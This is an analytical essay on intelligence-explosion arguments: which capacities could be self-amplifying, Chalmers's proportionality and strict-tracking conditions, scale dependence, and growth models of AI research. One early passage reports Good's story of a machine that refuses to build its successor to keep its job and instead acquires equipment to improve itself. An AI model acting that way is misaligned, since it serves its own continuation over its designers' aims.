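# Which cognitive capacities could be self-amplifying in an intelligence explosion

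## The intelligence explosion argument and its need for a self-amplifying capacity

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence to far beyond the human level, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. The best-known statement of the idea comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. The philosopher David Chalmers turned it into an argument with explicit premises in *The Singularity* (2010). Both versions depend on a feedback loop in which each system can build a better one. Anyone judging the argument has to ask what must improve for each improvement to make the next one possible.

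More than one capacity could be the self-amplifying one. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, splits the hypothesis into a quantity and two claims, that the quantity will grow at an accelerating pace and that this growth will cause a break in human history. It uses general intelligence as the quantity, as Good did. One could instead choose programming skill, the number of AI researchers, or the ability to acquire hardware, and some of these might be self-amplifying while others are not.

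### From a better designer to a better successor

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. (The proviso is missing where Chalmers quotes the passage.)

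The definition compares the machine with people, but an explosion depends on how the machine compares with its own successor. A machine could outdo every human engineer by designing the same things faster and with fewer mistakes, yet never design anything more intelligent than itself. Chalmers supplies the missing step for the first generation. If people built the machine, and it can build something more intelligent than the best machine people can build, then it can build something more intelligent than itself. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't extend to the second machine, which was designed by a machine, so we can no longer infer from its superiority to people that it can improve on itself. For the loop to continue, whatever made the second machine more intelligent must also have made it a better designer, by enough that it can design a more intelligent successor in turn.

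Good also recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this would be no great obstacle, since the machine could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". Unlike the first loop, this one depends on acquiring resources rather than designing minds. Good also answered the objection that a machine of merely human ability would be a waste of money, given how cheaply people produce human brains. If engineers could build such a machine at all, he thought it "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He gave no argument for this guess about returns on spending, though much depends on guesses of this kind.

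### Three premises and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers begins with three levels. AI, in his usage, is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises, put loosely, are these:

1. People will create AI within centuries.
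2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest.

He supports the first premise by pointing to the brain, which he takes to be a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on whether AI is created by an extendible method, meaning one that can be improved to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction reliably yields human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children, and a more exact emulation of a brain is not a more intelligent one. Direct programming, machine learning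 and artificial evolution look extendible, because engineers can improve the program or the learning algorithm and run it again. Present AI systems come from machine learning, a method that looks extendible.

The third premise introduces the explosion. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀. He assumes that if AI₁ is significantly more intelligent than AI₀, then AI₁ can create a system, AI₂, that is significantly more intelligent than any AI₀ could create. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and each later system, up to AI++. He calls this assumption a proportionality thesis, according to which increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

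The argument needs the gains to be proportionate, because self-improvement can continue forever without producing an explosion. Chalmers describes a case in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on without end. Every machine in that series is more intelligent than its maker, but the total improvement is only about 21 per cent.

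### Problems with the word "intelligence"

The premises assume that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between systems. Chalmers accepts this at first for simplicity and questions it later. Many psychologists believe that a general factor, g, underlies human performance on many different mental tasks. Others deny that any single thing deserves to be called intelligence, and some regard g as a statistical artefact. Even if g is real in humans, the correlations it is based on may not hold in machines.

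The performance of AI systems partly supports this worry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, calls their abilities "jagged" because leading systems reached gold-medal standard in mathematics competitions but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. A single number can nonetheless capture quite a lot. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance, and fitted one capability score to each model and one difficulty score to each test. The resulting rankings roughly matched users' experience. The researchers acknowledge that no single number cleanly captures a model's capabilities, and they chose one for simplicity.

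A proportionate increase in intelligence makes sense only on a scale with a real zero, as length has. Ho and colleagues had to choose the zero for their scale, because adding a constant to every score would have fitted the data equally well. They chose the difficulty of a benchmark called WinoGrande. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 2.65 and its predecessor GPT-4 scores 1.60, a difference of 66 per cent. If the zero were one unit lower, the scores would be 3.65 and 2.60, a difference of 40 per cent. So "a 10 per cent increase in intelligence" has no definite meaning until someone justifies a scale. Chalmers recognised a version of this problem. If his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts it to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence reasonably well.

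More intelligent systems also need not be better designers, and the benchmark data again hint at this. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test involving images. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that different companies optimise for different things. Writing code is much closer to building AI than interpreting pictures is, so two models with the same overall score could differ considerably in what they can build.

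### A capacity that feeds itself

Chalmers repairs the argument by replacing intelligence with any cognitive capacity, G, whose increase brings an at least proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. Such a capacity is self-amplifying. The argument also requires that people can create a system with more G than they have, and that some capacity we care about, H, rises when G rises far enough. If these conditions hold and systems use their capacities, both G and H explode.

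In the original argument, intelligence was both the self-amplifying capacity, G, and the target capacity, H. Separating the two allows for a much more modest G. Chalmers's example is programming ability as G and some specific kind of reasoning as H. People can plausibly create systems that program better than people do, and those systems could create still better programmers. Most of the capacities that make an explosion interesting are target capacities, such as doing science, making weapons, bringing about peace and being happy. Chalmers thinks many or most of these are not self-amplifying. Being happy, for example, does not make anyone better at building happy machines. Such capacities will explode only if they are tied to a self-amplifying one.

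The tie between G and H can be fairly loose. It only needs to hold within some type of system, and designers could then build only systems of that type. G may also rise together with the ability to create systems that have H, even if the designers don't have much H themselves. For example, an expert designer of minds might know how to make a happy mind without being happy.

Chalmers describes three kinds of obstacle that could prevent an explosion. Structural obstacles limit the growth of G itself. Ability might have a ceiling not far above the human level, people might be unable to build anything beyond their own level, or gains might shrink from one generation to the next. He regards shrinking gains as perhaps the most serious of these. A correlation obstacle arises if G explodes but the capacities of interest don't grow with it, as when programs become much better at writing programs but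 no better at science. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters described earlier, which leave an existing capacity unused. He expects the most likely of these to be motivational, since people or the machines may not want to continue.

Resource shortages are hard to classify in this scheme. In a footnote, Chalmers says that a lack of resources might count as an unfavourable circumstance or might show that the system never had the capacity, and that the choice will not matter much for his purposes. It does matter for judging whether a particular capacity is self-amplifying. If a system has ten thousand chips but could design a much better successor with a million, whether its design skill is self-amplifying depends on whether the chips count as part of the skill, part of the circumstances, or something the system has to obtain. How often this problem arises depends on how people make AI systems.

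### How developers build an AI system

Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They write code for a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and a training procedure then sets those strengths, called weights, from examples. (Good guessed as much: he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned by positive and negative reinforcement.)

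The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages of AI development. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they expose the network to billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that an automatic check finds correct. They then connect it to other software, such as a web browser or a memory, so that it can carry out tasks. AI researchers call the computing hardware and running time needed for all this "compute".

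The final training run comes at the end of a model's development and accounts for a small part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly a tenth went to the final training runs of models it released. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The error bars are wide, but all three companies spent most of the money on experiments to find out which ideas work, on generating artificial training data, and on unreleased models. A designer with brilliant ideas but no hardware to test them on would lack most of what these companies pay for.

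A laboratory can get a better system by using more compute or by making better use of the compute it has. Making better use of compute raises algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute is needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method matches last year's best model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, points out that the name is a little misleading because better data contributes as well as better algorithms. Efficiency is certainly rising fast, but nobody knows exactly how fast. Epoch AI puts the gain at several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold.

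One difficulty is that the gain from better algorithms depends on how much compute one has. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), a decade of progress that an earlier study estimated at 22,000-fold could amount to only twentyfold at small scales. At the scale of 2023 models, 72 per cent of the measured gain, counted logarithmically, came from a single change, the switch from an older kind of network to the Transformer, the design behind most current models. Such a change brings its full benefit only to someone with a great deal of hardware, so skill at improving algorithms is hard to separate from access to compute.

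People also make choices at every stage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides AI R&D into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. By mid-2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code and could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but people were still much better at choosing goals. A system that could do all of this work, including choosing goals, could design and develop its own successor. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and reported that it had not yet achieved it.

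### The candidates and the steps of the test

Several capacities might serve as G. General intelligence is the original candidate. Programming and AI design skill is narrower and closer to the work just described. General research ability is the ability to find and test new ideas in any field, including AI. A workforce of AI researchers might also amplify itself by becoming more efficient or more numerous, since software is easy to copy. Resource acquisition, the ability to obtain money, chips and energy, relates to the old remark about new equipment.

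The same steps apply to each candidate:

1. Define the capacity well enough to compare two systems, on a scale where ratios mean something.
2. Find the highest level of the capacity that a given system can build into another. This is the system's creation capacity, and at the start of the loop it has to exceed the system's own level.
3. Check whether multiplying the capacity by some factor multiplies the creation capacity by at least that factor, and for how many generations this continues.
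4. Add time. Work out how long one pass round the loop takes, whether improvements get harder to find, and which inputs, such as compute or human judgement, stay fixed in the meantime.
5. Identify the target capacities that rise along with it, if any do.
6. Look for anything that would keep the systems, or the people in charge of them, from using the capacity.
7. Compare the answers with measurements from laboratories where AI already does part of the work.

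## The formal condition for self-amplification

Chalmers ends his discussion of self-amplifying capacities with a page of formal analysis, which he tells readers they may skip. The analysis is useful for judging a particular capacity because the informal condition is incomplete. It requires that more G bring at least proportionately more ability to create G, but doesn't specify which systems must satisfy this or how to measure "proportionately".

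### Measuring a capacity and the ability to create it

He begins with what he calls a parameter, a function that assigns a positive number to every cognitive system. A parameter measures a capacity if one system gets a higher number than another exactly when it has more of the capacity. He adds in brackets that we might also want the sizes of the numbers to correspond to degrees of the capacity. But the argument requires this correspondence, because every later step compares ratios.

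He then constructs G′ from a parameter G. G′(x) is the highest value of G among all the systems that a system x has the capacity to create, so G′ is in the same units as G. If G is programming ability, an engineer's G′ is the programming ability of the best programmer the engineer could build, regardless of how useful the engineer's other software is.

Chalmers defends proportionality with an example that doesn't support it. He remarks that fairly small differences in design ability, such as the one between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to lead to large differences in what people design, which here means a computer versus nothing important. But no computer of Turing's time could design anything, so if G is design ability, Turing's G′ was about zero, like everybody else's. The example shows that a better designer makes better calculating machines, but calculating is a different capacity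 from designing.

In a passage quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh uses the same distinction to object that the idea of a singularity involves confusing the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve one's intelligence at it. He cites Chalmers as an example. This criticism is unfair to the formal analysis, in which G and G′ are separate and the link between them is an explicit premise. That premise may still be false for any given capacity.

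### Takeoff and strict tracking

G is self-amplifying relative to a starting system x if two things are true:

1. G′(x) > G(x). The starting system can build something with more G than it has itself.
2. G strictly tracks G′ in the systems downstream from x. Whenever one such system, a, has more G than another, b, then G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

We can call the first condition "takeoff", since Chalmers discusses its failure under that name. The second requires creation capacity to keep pace with G, so if a has twice as much G as b, the best system a can build must have at least twice as much G as the best system b can build.

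The inequality for strict tracking can be rearranged as G′(a)/G(a) ≥ G′(b)/G(b). The ratio G′/G can be called a system's improvement factor. A system with a factor of 1.5 can build another with 1.5 times its own G. Takeoff requires an improvement factor above 1 at the start, and strict tracking requires that the factor never falls as G rises.

Strict tracking and takeoff can each hold without the other. If every system can build another with exactly 80 per cent of its own G, strict tracking holds, but each generation is worse than the last. If people can build a programmer one and a half times as good as themselves, and that programmer can build nothing better than itself, takeoff succeeds, but the process ends after one step.

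Chalmers discusses a possible "teaching explosion", an example raised by a teacher at one of his talks. A superteacher is a teacher, trained by us, who surpasses every existing teacher. Because training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and so on. Chalmers doubts that teaching meets either condition for an explosion. We know how to train ordinary teachers, but no simple extension of the method obviously produces a superteacher. And a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, especially as they approach the limits of the brain. Teachers have been training teachers for thousands of years without an explosion, which suggests an improvement factor close to 1.

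The word "downstream" restricts the condition to systems that the process could reach. A system is downstream from x if a chain leads from x to it in which each system creates the next and each new system has more G than its creator. The starting system must also count, because the first step of the argument compares it with the system it creates. This restriction makes the condition easier to meet, since nobody has to show that G and G′ keep pace in every possible mind. It also limits which evidence is relevant. A present-day model with less G than its human makers is not downstream from them, so a correlation between skill and creation capacity among such models would not establish strict tracking among the systems the argument is about. Chalmers allows that a chain might start from a system far below the human level, if that system could improve itself, but he regards people as the clearest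 case of a system able to start one.

"People" could mean an individual or a group, though, and the values of G and G′ have to belong to the same system. Suppose a company of a thousand engineers builds a program that writes better code than any one of them. Takeoff looks secure if we take G from a single engineer and G′ from the company. But the company made the program, so strict tracking means comparing the program's creation capacity with the company's, and one superhuman programmer might well fall short of a thousand engineers working together.

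### The induction

Given both demands, the rest is arithmetic. Let AI₀ be the human starting point, AI₁ a system that people build with more G than they have, and δ the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀). Then:

- Strict tracking gives G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).
- People were able to build AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁).
- Therefore G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G(AI₁), and AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G.

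The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and to every later system. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level. If the human level is 1 and δ is 1.1, G is at least 1.21 in the second generation and 2.59 in the tenth, and it passes 100 by the forty-ninth. Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, G will reach arbitrarily high values.

A small first step does not prevent larger ones later. Suppose people could build a system 1.5 times as good as themselves but instead build one that is only 1.01 times as good. Their improvement factor is still 1.5, so by strict tracking the system's factor is at least 1.5, and it can build a successor 1.5 times as good as itself.

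Chalmers's second premise connects G to H, the capacity we care about. G loosely tracks H if, for any level of H we name, some level of G is high enough to guarantee it. This is a very weak link. Suppose H rises by one unit each time G rises tenfold. G then loosely tracks H, but if G grows by 10 per cent a generation, each unit of H takes about 24 generations. G does not even loosely track H if H levels off at 5 however high G goes.

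In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish a narrow capability, which helps to improve AI algorithms, from a broad one, which produces economic value. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up without growth in outside inputs. Their condition for algorithmic efficiency includes only the narrow capability, which is a reason to treat the two separately. Broad capability may follow, but better algorithms may also improve it less and less, for instance if data on practical skills is scarce. They acknowledge that this clean split is a strong simplification, since skill at optimising algorithms might well come with skill at mathematics, coding and other tasks whose results are easy to check.

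### When the gains shrink

Strict tracking can fail in different ways. For example, in Chalmers's series of gains of 10, 5, 2.5 per cent and so on, G levels off about 21 per cent above its starting value.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott used this kind of series to object to the argument, since its ever smaller increases approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require each system to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount δ, which rules out such a series. The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether each system can build a successor that much better. Chalmers agreed that this was the key issue, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to the symposium on his paper had focused on it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) also distinguishes the claim that a system improves itself recursively from the claim that it improves without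 bound.

Shrinking proportional gains can still add up to a large rise in G. Suppose that G′ = 1.5 × G^0.9, that people have G = 1, and that each system builds the best successor it can. People build a system with G = 1.5, which builds one with G = 1.5 × 1.5^0.9, or about 2.16. From people to the first system, G rises by a factor of 1.5 but G′ rises by a factor of only about 1.44, so strict tracking fails at the first step. G still keeps rising toward the level at which a system can build only its equal, where G = 1.5 × G^0.9. That level is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. With an exponent of 0.5, it is 1.5², or 2.25.

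| Rule | G after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 | Limit | Strict tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G′ = 1.5 × G | 1.5 | 7.6 | 57.7 | 3,325 | none | holds |
| G′ = 1.5 × G^0.9 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 35.2 | about 58 | fails |
| G′ = 1.5 × G^0.5 | 1.5 | 2.19 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | fails |
| Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% … | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | about 1.21 | fails |

The condition is therefore sufficient for a large rise but not necessary. Under the 0.9 rule, G passes ten times the human level in eight generations, compared with six under strict tracking. Failure of the condition therefore matters little if a tenfold rise counts as an explosion, but it does matter if the threshold is a hundredfold rise, which G never reaches under this rule.

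A small error in the exponent changes the limit enormously. Raising the exponent from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the limit from 58 to about 3,300 (1.5²⁰), and it is hard to imagine measuring AI design skill precisely enough to tell those exponents apart. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) finds the same sensitivity in a wider family of models. Tiny differences near the border between kinds of growth can determine the outcome, and our measurements of intelligence are rough and noisy.

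Growth can also be unlimited but too slow to matter much. If the gains in successive generations are 10 per cent, then a half of that, a third of that, a quarter of that and so on, G eventually exceeds any level, but it takes more than 600 generations to double.

### Conditions weaker than strict tracking

The induction requires only that the improvement factor stay at or above some fixed value greater than 1, so the factor doesn't have to rise or even hold steady. If it falls from 3 to 1.5 and then stays there, strict tracking fails, but G still grows by at least half in every generation. Chalmers allows for this when he says that the proportionality thesis could hold for one particular δ and not for every possible increase.

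He also says that G only needs to track G′ within one type of system, perhaps a particular architecture. People must be able to build a system of that type, and each such system must be able to build a better one of the same type. If the best successor a neural network could design were not a neural network, evidence about neural networks would no longer apply.

Nor does self-amplification have to last for ever. A hundredfold rise takes 49 generations at 10 per cent each, 12 at 50 per cent, or 7 if G doubles every time. If the target capacity needs a thousandfold rise in G, the first figure becomes 73. What happens to the improvement factor after that makes no difference to the result. (How long a generation lasts is a separate matter.)

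Finally, two capacities can be jointly self-amplifying, which means that high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. Suppose that a system's programming skill, P, and its skill at designing experiments, E, contribute equally to its successor's programming skill, so that P′ = 1.1 × √(P × E). Suppose the same formula gives E′, and both skills start at 1. If every system improves both skills in its successor, both grow by 10 per cent a generation without limit. If only programming improves, P rises to 1.1, then 1.15, and approaches a limit of 1.21, so programming is not self-amplifying on its own. Joint self-amplification also requires each skill to help the other enough. With P′ = 1.1 × P^0.5 × E^0.3, and the matching formula for E′, both skills level off at about 1.61.

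Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proves a similar result about research organisations. His model divides how strongly a gain in AI research ability raises later research productivity by how quickly further progress gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Several organisations can each have a ratio below 1 but a combined ratio above 1 if enough of their improvements reach one another. For example, if each of two laboratories has a ratio of 0.6 from its own improvements and another 0.6 from its rival's, the combined ratio is 1.2. In economics, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a condition for explosive growth when research in one sector raises productivity in others.

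These results concern growth rates in laboratories and industries, so they parallel Chalmers's idea but do not show that any two cognitive capacities are jointly self-amplifying. They do show that rejecting every capacity separately would not rule out an explosion, because one also has to consider what each capacity contributes to the others.

### How the verdict depends on the scale

Under the simplest self-amplifying rule, every system can build one with 1.1 times its own G. The improvement factor is always 1.1, so strict tracking holds. If the same systems are instead scored by the base-10 logarithm of G, starting from G = 10, the first score is 1 and each generation adds 0.0414. The improvement factor then falls from 1.041 at the start to 1.021 when the score reaches 2 and 1.010 when it reaches 4, so strict tracking fails even though the systems are the same.

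Chess is a real example. Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 per cent. Ord explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic strength score, where the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and therefore exponentially in strength. At 50 points a year, a program rated 3,400 gains about 1.5 per cent in Elo in the first year and a smaller percentage each year after that, while its strength grows by a third every year.

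Ord finds it unclear which description is better. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, defends Elo as the natural scale. Arpad Elo proposed it long before this debate, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes of equal width in Elo points. These are good reasons for chess officials to use it, but we can't infer from them whether a designer with twice the skill can build a product with twice the skill, which is the comparison strict tracking needs.

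Strict tracking survives if we double or square every value of G, because both sides of the inequality change in the same way. It can fail if we move the zero of the scale. For example, suppose G starts at 1 and follows the 1.1 rule, and we subtract 0.5 from every value. The improvement factor is then 1.2 for the first system and 1.18 for the second, so strict tracking fails, although every generation still gains more than 10 per cent. Ho and colleagues had to choose the zero of their benchmark scale, so a different choice could change a verdict based on ratios of its scores.

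Ord looks for conclusions that do not depend on the choice of measure. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. A measure and its logarithm are similar, so switching between them can change whether a process counts as exponential, but not whether it grows without bound. This removes much of the arbitrariness, but only for questions about unbounded growth.

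Other pairs of measures are not similar. One of Ord's examples compares the average time between a system's failures with the percentage of tasks it gets right. Suppose a system fails on 10 per cent of tasks and each generation halves the failure rate. Accuracy goes from 90 to 95 to 97.5 per cent and can never pass 100. The average number of tasks per failure goes from 10 to 20 to 40 and keeps doubling without limit. Measured by accuracy, the system shows diminishing returns, but measured by tasks per failure, G grows in perfect proportion.

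Any series of systems that keeps improving, even one that approaches a limit, will meet the condition on some scale. We could give the systems in the 21 per cent example the scores 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on.

Ord is also wary of the time horizon, a popular measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a system completes with a given reliability. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of the kind METR tests, at any length, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

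One way round the problem is to measure the whole loop instead of capability in the middle of it. Cunningham and colleagues use a capability scale derived from Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities by about 6.5 per cent. If they had used the square root of those values, the figure would be half as large, but each 1 per cent of capability would do twice as much for research effort, so the product of the two effects would be the same. The only scale that still matters is that of algorithmic efficiency, which is based on an amount of compute and so has a real zero. However, Ord points out that models of this kind describe an explosion of efficiency, or of AI labour, and not strictly one of intelligence.

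Changing the scale on which G is measured doesn't affect takeoff, because it never alters which of two systems has more G. But takeoff can still fail under a measure that ranks systems differently. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that no ordinary computer can create a machine with powers beyond ordinary computation, and concluded that AI could never reach superintelligence. Chalmers answered that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so the class is a poor measure of intelligence. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) defines a measure on which, under its assumptions, no single system can design a more intelligent one, although several designers working together might. Even valid results of this kind may have little bearing on a capacity like programming, unless the measure ranks systems roughly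 by programming skill.

### What survives rescaling

Since rescaling preserves the order of systems, it cannot change whether a series of them ever overtakes a particular one. This gives us a version of the condition that needs no ratios. Choose a target level by describing what a system at that level can do, such as run an AI laboratory without human help. G will reach the target, if systems use their capacities, when two things are true:

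1. Every system below the target, from the starting point on, can build a better one.
2. The steps do not shrink to a limit below the target.

The first requirement is not enough alone. Suppose the target is G = 3, every system below 2 can build one that closes half the remaining distance to 2, and every system from 2 to 3 can build one with twice its own G. Every system below the target can then build a better one, but a chain that starts at 1 goes to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, and never reaches the systems that can double G.

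Once we fix a target, the two measures of reliability give the same result. If the target is at most one failure in a thousand tasks, the seventh improvement is the first to reach it, whether we measure reliability as a percentage or in tasks per failure. Likewise, a 2018 Princeton CITP post notes that perfect play sets a ceiling for chess programs on both rating scales, and cites an estimate of about 3,600 Elo points for that ceiling.

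### A checklist for judging a capacity

1. Name the capacity and the system that has it. "Programming ability" could belong to one model, to a thousand copies of it, or to a laboratory with all its staff and chips. If the chips count as part of the first system, its successors need chips too.

2. Fix the scale before looking at the results. The amount of compute needed for a given result is a good choice because half as much has a definite meaning. If the capacity has no scale of this kind, name a target and ask whether the chain of successors would get there.

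3. Show that the capacity itself causes the gain. Strict tracking is only a correlation, and it could hold because later systems also have more hardware. Chess programs improved steadily for decades, but people wrote them and ran them on ever faster computers, so the trend tells us nothing about whether chess skill amplifies itself. Burtsev warns that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. The best test would give two systems with different levels of G the same hardware, data and human help, and compare the successors they build.

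4. Find where the gains stop. Some limits are easy to calculate: Cunningham and colleagues point out that if low-level code runs at 50 per cent efficiency, improving it can at most double its performance. Others are harder to foresee, and Ord lists limits in hardware, algorithms and training data that could all apply well below the limits of intelligence. Self-amplification may also end before the capacity reaches its ceiling. In Burtsev's reference model, the rate at which progress gets harder doubles by halfway to the ceiling and is five times its initial value at 80 per cent of the way. If the feedback starts out two and a half times as strong as it needs to be and stays constant, self-amplification ends at 60 per cent, and any further progress comes with weakening feedback.

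## Adding time, diminishing returns and fixed inputs to the test

Chalmers counts generations but leaves out how long each one takes. At 10 per cent growth per generation, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations. That would be about four years if each generation took a month, and nearly five centuries if each took ten years. His informal premises include "soon after", but he acknowledges that the conclusion he draws from them omits the phrase. He confirms in his reply to critics that an explosion has to be rapid, so a rise over five centuries would hardly qualify.

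To justify "soon after", Chalmers adds the premise that machines above the human level will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Later steps would then take less time than the step from people to the first such machine, but each step need not be shorter than the one before. Steps that keep getting shorter would require what he calls a speed explosion, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and the designers are programs that run on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers points out that speed and intelligence could each explode without the other. For example, a program might come to think a million times faster without having better ideas.

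### The growth equation

Economists bring in time by relating how fast a quantity grows to how much of it there already is. The usual equation is

dA/dt = kA^m

Here A is the amount of the capacity, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent m determines how strongly the present level of A affects further progress. (Ord and many economists write r for this exponent, but r has another meaning in research on AI progress, which comes up shortly.)

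If m is 0, progress does not depend on A, and A grows linearly. If m is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially; if m is ½, for example, it grows with the square of time. If m is 1, A grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If m is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Mathematicians call this a singularity, and it appears on a graph as a vertical asymptote.

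We can see why by comparing doubling times. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate, kA^(m−1). Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(m−1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1−m) times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If m is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so the next two take 10.4 and 9.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take about 93 months in total. If m is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit.

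| m | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold rise | Time to a millionfold rise | Date of the asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 75 years | 2,470 years | none |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | 101 years | none |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years | none |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |

The cases are hard to tell apart at first. Three doublings take 32 months if m is 1.2 and 42 months if m is 0.8, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide.

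Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The equation would stop fitting before the date when it reaches infinity, because it leaves out some limit. It might still fit well over a wide range of capabilities, even if only for a short time. In the table, the second thousandfold rise at m = 1.2 takes only 17 months.

The choice of scale matters here too. Squaring every value of A turns an m of 1.2 into 1.1, and taking logarithms turns an m of 1 into 0. At least when A measures the results of research, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) suggests using the scale on which exponentially growing research effort eventually produces exponential growth in A.

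The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an earlier, looser version of the growth equation in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the rate at which intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does the design work itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, m is 1.

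Bostrom's ratio is a helpful reminder that better designers may face harder problems, but it leaves open how to measure optimization power and recalcitrance. Suppose a team of fixed size raises a system's score from 100 to 110 in one year and from 200 to 215 in a later year. Recalcitrance has fallen if we count points, since the team gained 15 instead of 10, but it has risen if we count percentages, since the gain shrank from 10% to 7.5%.

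### Jones's model of research

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model in 1995 that makes the two sides of Bostrom's ratio more precise. Economists developed it to explain technological progress in general, and several of them now apply it to AI. In the notation that Ord uses, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each one is. The parameter λ describes how output changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 41 per cent.

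The parameter β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, an effect called "fishing out". If β is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in A cuts the growth rate a fixed team can achieve to a tenth. A fixed human workforce therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth if β is above 0. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential population growth, which better technology made possible.

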